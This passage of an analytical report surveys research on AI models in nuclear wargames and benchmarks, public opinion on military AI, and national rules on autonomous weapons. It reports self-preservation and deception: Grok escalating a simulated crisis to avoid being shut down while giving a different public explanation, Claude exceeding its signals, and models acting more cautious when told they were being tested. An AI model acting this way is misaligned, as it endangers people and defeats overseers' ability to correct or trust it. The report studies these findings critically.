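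At least one side reached 450 or more in 95 per cent of the games, and 850 or more in 76 per cent. No model ever chose a concession.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in which its action matched its signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or more | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
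| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Payne's figure of 95 per cent for tactical nuclear use may be too high, because it covers every move that scored 450 or more, including the steps at 850 and 950, which are threats. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75 per cent, close to the average of the three models' separate rates.

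All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the simulation raised it. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with one up to three steps higher, and told only the side that had made the move that this was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, mistook them for cases in which the models had gone beyond their own reasoning.

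Claude did what it had signalled 84 per cent of the time on the lower part of the escalation ladder. On the middle part, which runs from a nuclear demonstration to a first tactical strike, it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust and then exploiting it.

Some of this pattern may come from how Payne measured it. He counted an action as matching a signal if the two were within 50 points. All the conventional steps lie between 3 and 100, so a leader who announced border raids (50) and launched an all-out conventional war (100) would count as truthful. Higher up, most steps are at least 100 points apart, so a difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch. The spacing doesn't explain why Claude's mismatches in the middle of the ladder were nearly all upward, so Payne's interpretation is probably at least partly right.

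The signals may not have been able to deceive anyone at the time. In the appendix, Payne describes them in one place as a way to communicate within a turn, but writes elsewhere that neither side saw the other's signal before committing to a move. If the second description is right, a false signal could affect only a model's reputation. In Payne's most dramatic example of deception, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of a game, then on turn 19 chose a large nuclear attack and signaled exactly that attack.

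### Deadlines and rewards

Nine games had no deadline, and the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side holding more territory would win. GPT-5.2's median highest move was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It reached 450 or higher in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

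The games with deadlines also had stories that no open-ended game on Payne's list used. In one, the leaders were told that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they were warned that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". The results therefore don't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. Payne acknowledges this, but he thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the more likely cause.

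The scoring also favoured escalation. After each turn, the side that had made the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a lead of five points won the game. Heavy fighting wore down both armies, but the score did not count dead civilians or reward peace. A model that made a concession would normally lose ground, so the fact that no model made one is partly competent play. But the rules did not make nuclear war inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis about alliances, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns.

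In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models lead two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute in a simulated game. The models set their own agendas and could describe any move they liked. They avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then gave that side the goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

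They suggest that escalation comes from the objectives of a game and not from the models' dispositions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, put more weight on the models' training texts. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that enemies will believe them. Both explanations could be true, since a model might learn from such texts how to pursue the objective a game gives it. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't tell the explanations apart. A proper test would run the same model through the same story hundreds of times, with and without the objective.

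### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI built a benchmark for nuclear policy, which is a standard set of questions for comparing models. Scale AI announced it on 3 December in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 are about escalation in a crisis. The rest are about whether to join an arms control agreement, how strongly to oppose another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons.

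The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time. In a crisis, the models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The benchmark measures how often a model picks each option, how consistent it is, and what changes its choice, but it doesn't grade answers as right or wrong.

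The models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, nuclear threats and use ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models.

A model that was cautious in one area could be forceful in another. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini chose "no escalation" in 58 per cent of its crisis answers, more than any other model, but rejected arms control in 69 per cent. The limited choice of answers may explain some of the refusals. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating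 under certain conditions.

The models' choices depended more on which country they were deciding for than on added pressure. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear option an average of 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

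Models gave the same answer to an escalation question in all five runs only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Even a fairly consistent model could produce the first figure, because one that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would give it five times in a row only 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). The second figure is more worrying, because a leader who asked once could receive a recommendation for a nuclear threat when asking again would have produced a different one. The researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. Turning it down would make the advice more repeatable, but it wouldn't remove the underlying reason the model was close to choosing either option.

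### Comparisons with people

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models as the leaders of invented countries. The models chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to start arms races. In rare cases, they used nuclear weapons.

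Later work has confirmed that models' choices are hard to predict. It has also confirmed that models rarely use nuclear weapons, except in Payne's games. League and Dawson's first two games cast doubt on the idea that models escalate regardless of the situation.

Rivera's team had no human players. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. In Payne's summary, the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write only that they can be more aggressive. Both Payne and Jensen's team report that the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed.

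*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference between models and people. Six models and groups of students at American universities received the same briefings and lists of possible actions for crises concerning the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round, with the students in the middle of the range. Claude and Gemini raised the severity most, while ChatGPT changed little.

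Those percentages are hard to judge without knowing how often two groups of students would agree with each other. The models did not agree closely among themselves either, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the students lowered the score only to 0.39.

People also start nuclear wars in games. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that escalation could be controlled. League and Dawson point out that games push human players to act more than real life does. Payne calls the models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high "by historical standards", but this compares models in a game with presidents in real crises, so it cannot separate the effect of using a model from the effect of playing a game.

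### Whether models behave the same outside a game

Models respond differently when a question is presented as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Several, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A wargame may therefore show what a model does without its usual reluctance. An official who asked the direct question might get no answer, or might learn to get one by calling the crisis an exercise. Some models also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

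A model that recognises a safety test may look more peaceful than it otherwise would. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and cost. In half of the trials, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answer for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12.

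The sentence mentions human values, so a model could take it as an instruction to consider them. Chupilkin's design can't separate that effect from the effect of being tested, so the result doesn't prove that the models were hiding their real preferences. Either way, a government that tests a model under a similar label will probably get more cautious advice during the test than in daily use.

Newer models still show odd inconsistencies, though the evidence is informal. In a November blog post, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) describes a choice between losing 1,000 civilians and killing 1,000 enemy civilians to save them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States against China, but never when it led China against the United States in an identically worded scenario. It gave moral arguments for both choices and never cited the enemy's identity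 as a reason. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

### Escalation, unpredictability and misread signals

The evidence does not establish that models escalate more than people. Lamparth's comparison supports the claim for older models in one crisis, and Solopova's gives it little support. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people answer the same questions as the models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models bargained over Greenland, also had no human comparison group and names a matched one as the most useful next step.

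The evidence that models are unpredictable is much stronger. Their choices change with the wording, the language and the country, and sometimes vary even when the inputs are identical. It is unknown whether they are less predictable than people, because experts can't be given the same crisis repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers. A model may be too predictable in one respect, since an enemy who can buy the same model could rehearse a crisis against it thousands of times, which is impossible with a president.

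In Payne's games, models sometimes misread their opponents. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a threat. In another, Claude was close to victory when it took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and it lost. Most forecasts were more accurate. Depending on the model, between 51 and 66 per cent were within 50 points of the opponent's move, though that margin is generous for conventional war. Human leaders also misread each other, and these experiments don't show whether models do so more often.

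### What a government can learn from the tests

A government that wants advice from a model can use such tests to find faults. It should test the system it will use, with the same instructions and documents, because those can change the answers. It can ask the same question many times, swap the countries, reword the threat and remove any hint of a test. If changing only an irrelevant detail changes the recommendation, the advice on that question isn't reliable. In a real crisis, officials could also repeat important questions and tell the leader how often the model gave each answer.

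Passing a test proves much less than failing one. A model that recommends a disastrous strike in 1 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of never doing so in 300 independent trials. The trials also cover only crises that somebody thought of. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) argues that governments should keep the results of AI wargames out of planning and policy until someone has made an auditable case that they are safe to use. When a model both plays and referees, it determines what each side tries and what happens next, so the game can appear to confirm a mistaken assumption about war. Matlin thinks such games are useful for now as stress tests of AI advisers. Panda and Reddie would also use AI to help write scenarios and analyse what human players did.

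Suppose a model passed every test, and 97 of its 100 recommendations in crises were sound. People often rely on such advice too much, but a leader who reviewed the recommendations might stop two of the three bad ones, and might also reject five good ones. In a trade dispute, the country might do better by following the model every time. If one of the three bad recommendations is a nuclear launch, the chance to stop it is worth rejecting five good ones. A model's average quality is a reason to listen to its advice, but whether to give it authority depends on its worst mistakes and on whether anyone can reverse them.

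Whether advice is good also depends on the goal, which the adviser doesn't choose. League and Dawson's game turned nuclear when one side had orders to win the dispute. A model that pursued this goal skilfully would be giving good advice to a government that wanted the territory almost whatever the losses, and terrible advice to one that mostly wanted to avoid war. A leader who receives the recommendation can notice the goal it assumes and change it, but a model with authority to act would pursue whatever goal someone had given it beforehand. A state might want that to make its threats more believable, as with automatic retaliation, but this reason for delegating doesn't depend on the quality of the model's advice.

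A model that holds authority may also act to keep it. Fitoussi told five models that they were managing a crisis for a government after a minor naval incident, and all of them chose a diplomatic protest. He then added that parliament would shut the model down that night if it chose de-escalation again. Four of the models still chose the protest in nearly every run, but Grok escalated in 299 of 300, even though this raised the risk of war to 10 per cent. Its private reasoning usually mentioned staying in command, but its public explanation was about the danger of leaving the crisis to humans.

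## Which uses and which risks the public accepts

A government needs surveys to learn how many mistakes by a machine its citizens will tolerate, because testing the machine only shows how often it makes them. An accepted risk is a chance of harm that people know about and would still take for a benefit, such as winning a battle or bringing a pilot home.

Most people who answer these surveys are accepting risks that other people would bear. When an army sends a machine instead of a patrol, its own soldiers are safer, but foreign civilians bear the risk that the machine picks the wrong target. If two automated forces start a war that neither government wanted, everyone is in danger, including the respondents. A person could reasonably accept one of these risks and refuse the other, but a question like "Do you support autonomous weapons?" doesn't specify who would be at risk, so each respondent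 has to guess.

People who say they oppose autonomous weapons can also mean different things. Some would refuse such a weapon however well it worked, while others object to its mistakes and could change their minds if tests showed that it worked well enough.

### Six uses in nine countries

The broadest recent evidence comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for Jungherr and colleagues between 28 January and 2 March 2026. It covered 9,000 internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

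Three of the uses were non-lethal: analysing satellite images to find supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that jam enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Within each set, the researchers intended the machine's share of the decision to grow from one use to the next.

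| Average rating | Satellite images | Evacuation routes | Jamming drones | Air-strike targets | Attack options | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
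| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

The autonomous weapon came last in every country. Ratings for the other five uses were much closer together. Americans, for example, rated target identification and attack suggestions almost equally, but rated the weapon that needs no human half a point lower.

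The researchers class attack suggestions as a use with a human in the loop, though their question doesn't mention a human. Either way, software that finds targets or suggests attacks is decision support, and people hardly objected to it. Lavender and Maven are software of this kind, and an officer who approves targets in seconds adds very little to the choice. An army could therefore delegate most of the decision and still stay within what the public accepts.

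The paper gives the scale's midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The error matters only for Britain's rating of the autonomous weapon, which at 3.89 is above 3.5 but below 4. Elsewhere the paper correctly counts this as the only rating in the survey below the midpoint. The margin of error is about ±0.14, because 767 people answered the question and their opinions varied widely. British opinion was therefore neutral or slightly hostile on average.

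The wording probably made the weapon more acceptable. It described a defence system on a battlefield and did not mention civilians, and "enemy units" could mean tanks, drones or people. The researchers expect stronger moral opposition to an offensive weapon.

This may also explain why Taiwanese respondents gave the autonomous weapon 5.06 even though they agreed strongly, averaging 5.71 out of 7, that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control. Some of them may not have pictured the weapon killing anyone. Others may believe in the principle but set it aside when asked about a specific weapon they would like their country to have.

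In France, 28.5 per cent of answers were "cannot assess", compared with only about 7 per cent in China and Taiwan. The averages in the table leave out people who answered none of the six questions. These people were more likely to object to autonomous weapons on principle, so the averages may overstate support slightly. The survey closed two days after the United States attacked Iran, too early to record reactions to Minab.

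### Who supports military AI

Nationality explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in overall support, and the rest was between people in the same country. Britain and Taiwan are more than a point apart on average in their support for the autonomous weapon, but people within Britain typically differ from the British average by almost two points (the standard deviation). A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that nationality also explains about 5 per cent of the variation in support for that weapon alone.

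Jungherr and colleagues then looked for attitudes that predict support. Each number below is the change in support, in points on the seven-point scale, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that attitude, holding the other attitudes constant.

| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous weapon only |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | 0.23 | 0.13 |
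| AI endangers society | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| International rules and institutions work | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| The major powers behave responsibly | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Machines must not decide to kill | −0.02 | −0.17 |

The questions about AI's benefits covered economic growth, government planning, parties' communication with voters, and help against threats to humanity's existence. None concerned war, yet each extra point on that seven-point measure was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI. The researchers conclude that people largely judge military AI as they judge AI in general, although a survey taken at one time cannot prove that one attitude causes the other.

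The comparison somewhat understates the influence of moral opposition, because someone who thinks machines must never decide to kill has no reason to object to software that reads satellite images. For the autonomous weapon alone, moral opposition clearly reduced support, but belief in AI's benefits still had about four times as much weight.

People who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people may think their country needs such a powerful technology if its rivals have it. Alternatively, a high danger score may only mean that someone considers AI important, in both good and bad ways.

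Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. This would make unrelated opinions look connected, because agreeing with the statements about risk, benefit or international order always produces a higher score. It could also hide part of the conflict between moral opposition and support for military AI, since agreeing with the statements of moral opposition raises the score too. The researchers removed 1,388 people who rushed or gave suspiciously uniform answers, but that wouldn't exclude people with a milder habit of agreeing.

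Support was slightly higher among people in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain who distrusted Russia, and among Americans and Britons who trusted the United States.

### Support depends on the question

People tend to express more resistance when asked whether they support or oppose autonomous weapons. In an older poll, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, only 22 per cent were in favour. Sixty per cent of Chinese respondents were opposed, whereas the 2026 Chinese sample gave the autonomous defence system an average of 4.98 out of 7. Opinion may have softened between the two surveys, but Ipsos asked about weapons that choose and attack targets in war, which sounds more threatening than a defence system.

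Surveys of Americans have covered the widest range of questions. Gallup asked about developing autonomous weapons in spring 2025. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, asked people to choose between deploying them and only researching them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI, asked about human approval. The Program for Public Consultation, in *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, briefed people and showed them arguments on both sides before asking about a treaty.

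| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Should the US develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | 39% support, 48% oppose |
| Gallup | What if other nations develop them first? | 53% support, 32% oppose |
| ITIF | Should the US deploy AI-controlled weapons or only research them? | 21% deploy, 49% research only, 13% neither |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Should policy require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill? | 73% yes, about 12% no |
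| Program for Public Consultation | Should the US work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons? | 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats in favour |

These answers are compatible. A person could want the army to study autonomous weapons, keep them in storage, require human approval for every shot and negotiate a ban. That person would count as a supporter in one poll and an opponent in another.

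In the ITIF poll, 54 per cent of respondents were concerned about AI errors in high-stakes military situations with no human to intervene, and 53 per cent about other nations using military AI against the United States. Politicians who want to slow down military AI and those who want to speed it up can therefore both claim public support.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Experiments can separate objections to errors from objections to machines by varying the error rate. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did this in *Algorithmic Aversion*, a study of 999 Americans in June 2022. Participants imagined a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group, in Nigeria. Its commander has heard of a suspected training camp in a village and can attack it with either a drone controlled by a pilot or one that selects its own target. Both options keep UN troops out of danger, so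 the difference in risk affects only the villagers.

Only 7 per cent of participants who were given no information about errors chose the autonomous drone. The reported odds of choosing it were twice as high among participants who read that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, which implies that roughly 13 per cent chose it. Among those who read that the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make this mistake, the odds were about ten times those of the second group, which implies roughly 61 per cent. A much larger advantage for the autonomous drone made little further difference, with an implied share of roughly 66 per cent.

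People evidently assumed that the autonomous drone was more likely to hit the wrong target than the piloted one unless they read otherwise. A separate sample of 300 people estimated that risk at around 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Much of the opposition was therefore based on a factual belief that information could change.

But about a third still chose the pilot when the machine was much safer for civilians. Some may have rejected the machine outright, and others may not have believed the figures.

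Surprisingly, telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not measurably increase support for the autonomous drone. In another sample of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by such a drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. People who cared more about human dignity tended to prefer the pilot, though many set this concern aside if the autonomous drone made fewer errors. Few seem to have reasoned like Asaro, who would have a human make the decision however well the machine performed, though their preferences don't show that he is wrong.

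The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about errors, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support was highest in China.

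People who object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds may still accept them if the weapons' results change. *Morally opposed* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) sorts attitudes by whether a person holds them with moral conviction, and by whether the concern is about the weapon itself or its results. Someone certain that killing civilians is wrong may oppose autonomous weapons today and later demand them, with equal conviction, if they turn out to spare civilians. In two surveys of Americans, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had different kinds of reasons, and that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians.

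A weapon's reputation can also matter more to the public than how many civilians it kills. *Too Brutal for War* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) asked Americans to judge strikes that differed in expected civilian deaths, chance of success and type of weapon. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use*, respondents preferred strikes that would kill fewer civilians, even when those strikes were less likely to succeed. But they often supported a weapon they favoured over a less lethal one they disliked. If autonomous weapons had a bad enough reputation, the public might reject them even if they were proven to save civilians.

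There is less evidence about the other people at risk. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke examined whether drones make Americans more willing to support military action, a question close to Heyns's worry that wars could become easier to start. They found important but "nuanced" effects. But remote control already protects pilots, so the study provides little evidence about what people would accept in exchange for letting the drone choose its targets.

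The risk of escalation appears even less often in these surveys. The British experiments on automated nuclear threats come closest, but they tested how people would respond to Russia's automated system. Someone who would back down when facing an enemy's system might still oppose their own government building one.

### When a rival has the weapon

News about a rival's weapons changes public support for such weapons without changing anyone's estimate of how well they work. It makes people consider the risk of losing a war to a country that has them.

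In Gallup's poll of 3,128 adults, support for American development of autonomous weapons rose by 14 percentage points when respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that strong support rose by 13 points, to 25 per cent. The headline names China, but Gallup's summary refers to "other nations" in general, so the shift may not reflect feelings about China in particular.

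Horowitz had found something similar nearly a decade earlier. He started from a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter in which a majority of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) asked a version of Carpenter's question but gave some respondents more context. Opposition weakened substantially when the weapons were described as more useful than the alternatives. He later told a student newspaper, The Colgate Maroon-News, that moral qualms disappear once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology.

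Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), on the blog Duck of Minerva, that answers prompted in this way do not measure the public conscience. The dispute has legal consequences because of the Martens Clause. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) and credited Carpenter with the survey that led to his own.

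Carpenter has a point, because a question that presents a weapon as necessary already assumes much of what is in dispute. But people who are given no context supply their own, as their guesses about drone errors show. Asking both versions is more informative than asking only one, because the difference in answers shows how much of the opposition depends on circumstances.

DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield*, asked 2,500 Americans about arms control. Reading that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for them, and so did reading that allies were. Fear alone is hard to accept as an explanation for the effect of allies, and perhaps people also take allies' development of such weapons as a sign that respectable countries find them acceptable.

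Competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This is good news for arms control, because people who want to match a rival's weapons may be just as willing to give them up if the rival does too. They resemble the states in the earlier game that prefer mutual restraint but will not risk holding back alone.

### Whether opinion holds governments back

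Public opinion can influence the people who make these decisions. In survey experiments, politicians who saw polling data changed their views on international questions, and officers became warier of recommending force when the public opposed it. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the Minab report until after the midterm elections, which suggests they expected voters to care.

Carpenter's 2013 survey, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, found that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. This is a problem for anyone who argues that civilians should leave the matter to the military. But the survey is 13 years old, and soldiers who have since watched drones dominate the war in Ukraine may think differently.

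The British public gave the autonomous weapon the lowest rating of the nine countries in early 2026. By June, British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". If the government drops the requirement and suffers no political damage, that will be evidence that mild public disapproval doesn't constrain it. Officials may also expect the public to accept the change, since they are giving voters the same reason that raised support in Gallup's poll.

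Governments are well placed to lead public opinion on autonomous weapons. Horowitz found that the way political leaders present these weapons shapes attitudes to them, and the many "cannot assess" answers suggest that a lot of people are undecided. Support also depends heavily on what rivals are building and how often the weapons hit the wrong people. Voters learn about both largely from defence ministries, which have reasons to exaggerate rivals' progress and play down the errors. If an opponent would accept an autonomous drone that killed fewer civilians than a pilot, they need error rates from someone other than the military that wants to use it.

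## What national policies allow machines to decide

An army today could build a drone that searches a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for an hour, has no radio link, and attacks any tank of one particular model. An officer chooses the area, the hour and the model, but nobody approves the attack itself. No major military power has a public policy that clearly forbids this drone. Governments differ over who must clear it before it enters service, what a commander must know before launching it, and whether a similar machine may target people.

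The table shows governments' positions as of early December 2026. Some governments have published only a few sentences on the subject, so several entries are inferences from general statements.

| | May it attack objects without approval of each attack? | May it attack people? | Who must approve or control it | New international law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Not prohibited, but needs senior review | Three senior officials, twice, unless the weapon is exempt | No; has proposed a voluntary code |
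| Britain | Yes, with "context-appropriate human involvement" | Same test | Depends on the context | No |
| France | Yes, within limits that commanders set | Same test | The human chain of command | Supports outlawing full autonomy |
| China | Yes, unless the weapon has five features | Same test | People with "ultimate responsibility" | A ban on use only |
| Russia | Yes, under some form of human control | Same test | The person responsible for using force | No |
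| Israel | Yes | No public ban | People at various stages, from design to deployment | No |
| India | Yes | No public ban | The armed forces, under the existing law of war | Not yet |
| Ukraine | Yes, in practice | Reportedly, in a test | Commanders, in practice | Not among the 40 states that had called for it by 2021 |
| ICRC proposal | Yes, within strict limits | No | A person who can supervise and step in | Yes |

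Only the American review rules and the ICRC's proposal distinguish between human targets and equipment such as tanks, even though people may surrender and recognising a surrender is one of the hardest tasks for a machine.

### The American directive

The United States has the most detailed public rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association noted when the Pentagon revised the text that year. It also doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander may have exercised enough judgement before launch if she sends a tank-hunting drone into a desert where she expects only enemy tanks, but perhaps not if she sends it into a town.

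The revision relies on definitions and reviews. Horowitz, whose office wrote it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The definitions depend on how the operator picks the target. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a single target or a "specific target group." A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but every tank of a certain model is not. An officer who has seen six tanks in a wood and sends a drone after them is using it semi-autonomously. If she sends it to find whatever tanks are in the district, she is using an autonomous weapon. A drone that can work both ways is reviewed as an autonomous weapon.

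The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. They review it again before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its commander intended, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

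Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles skip both reviews if they fire only at objects. A new gun like the Phalanx could therefore go through ordinary procurement, but an autonomous weapon that selects people would need both approvals. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Congress addressed notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which is listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

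The directive requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This resembles Simpson and Müller's tolerance level, except that the directive gives no error rate. The directive also exempts cyber weapons, although cyberspace is where fighting at machine speed is easiest to imagine. It doesn't cover systems that are not weapons either, so software like Maven can propose a thousand targets without being subject to it.

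### The American changes of 2026

The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further than the directive in describing what might come next. Its new chapter on the future says that fast wars and adversaries' AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast. Doctrine guides how staffs plan attacks but cannot approve a weapon. The document also says that AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. An appendix makes commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. According to NDTV, the newest public edition dates from 2018.

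President Trump then signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive itself and requiring officials to review it every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

The memorandum would allow a large change. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor how they work and take corrective action as needed. A person who can do that is on the loop and need not approve anything in advance. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum, and "human oversight" appears only once, in a complaint that competitors neglect it. But the new directive must ensure that AI respects the chain of command, and the Pentagon could meet that requirement by keeping the existing reviews.

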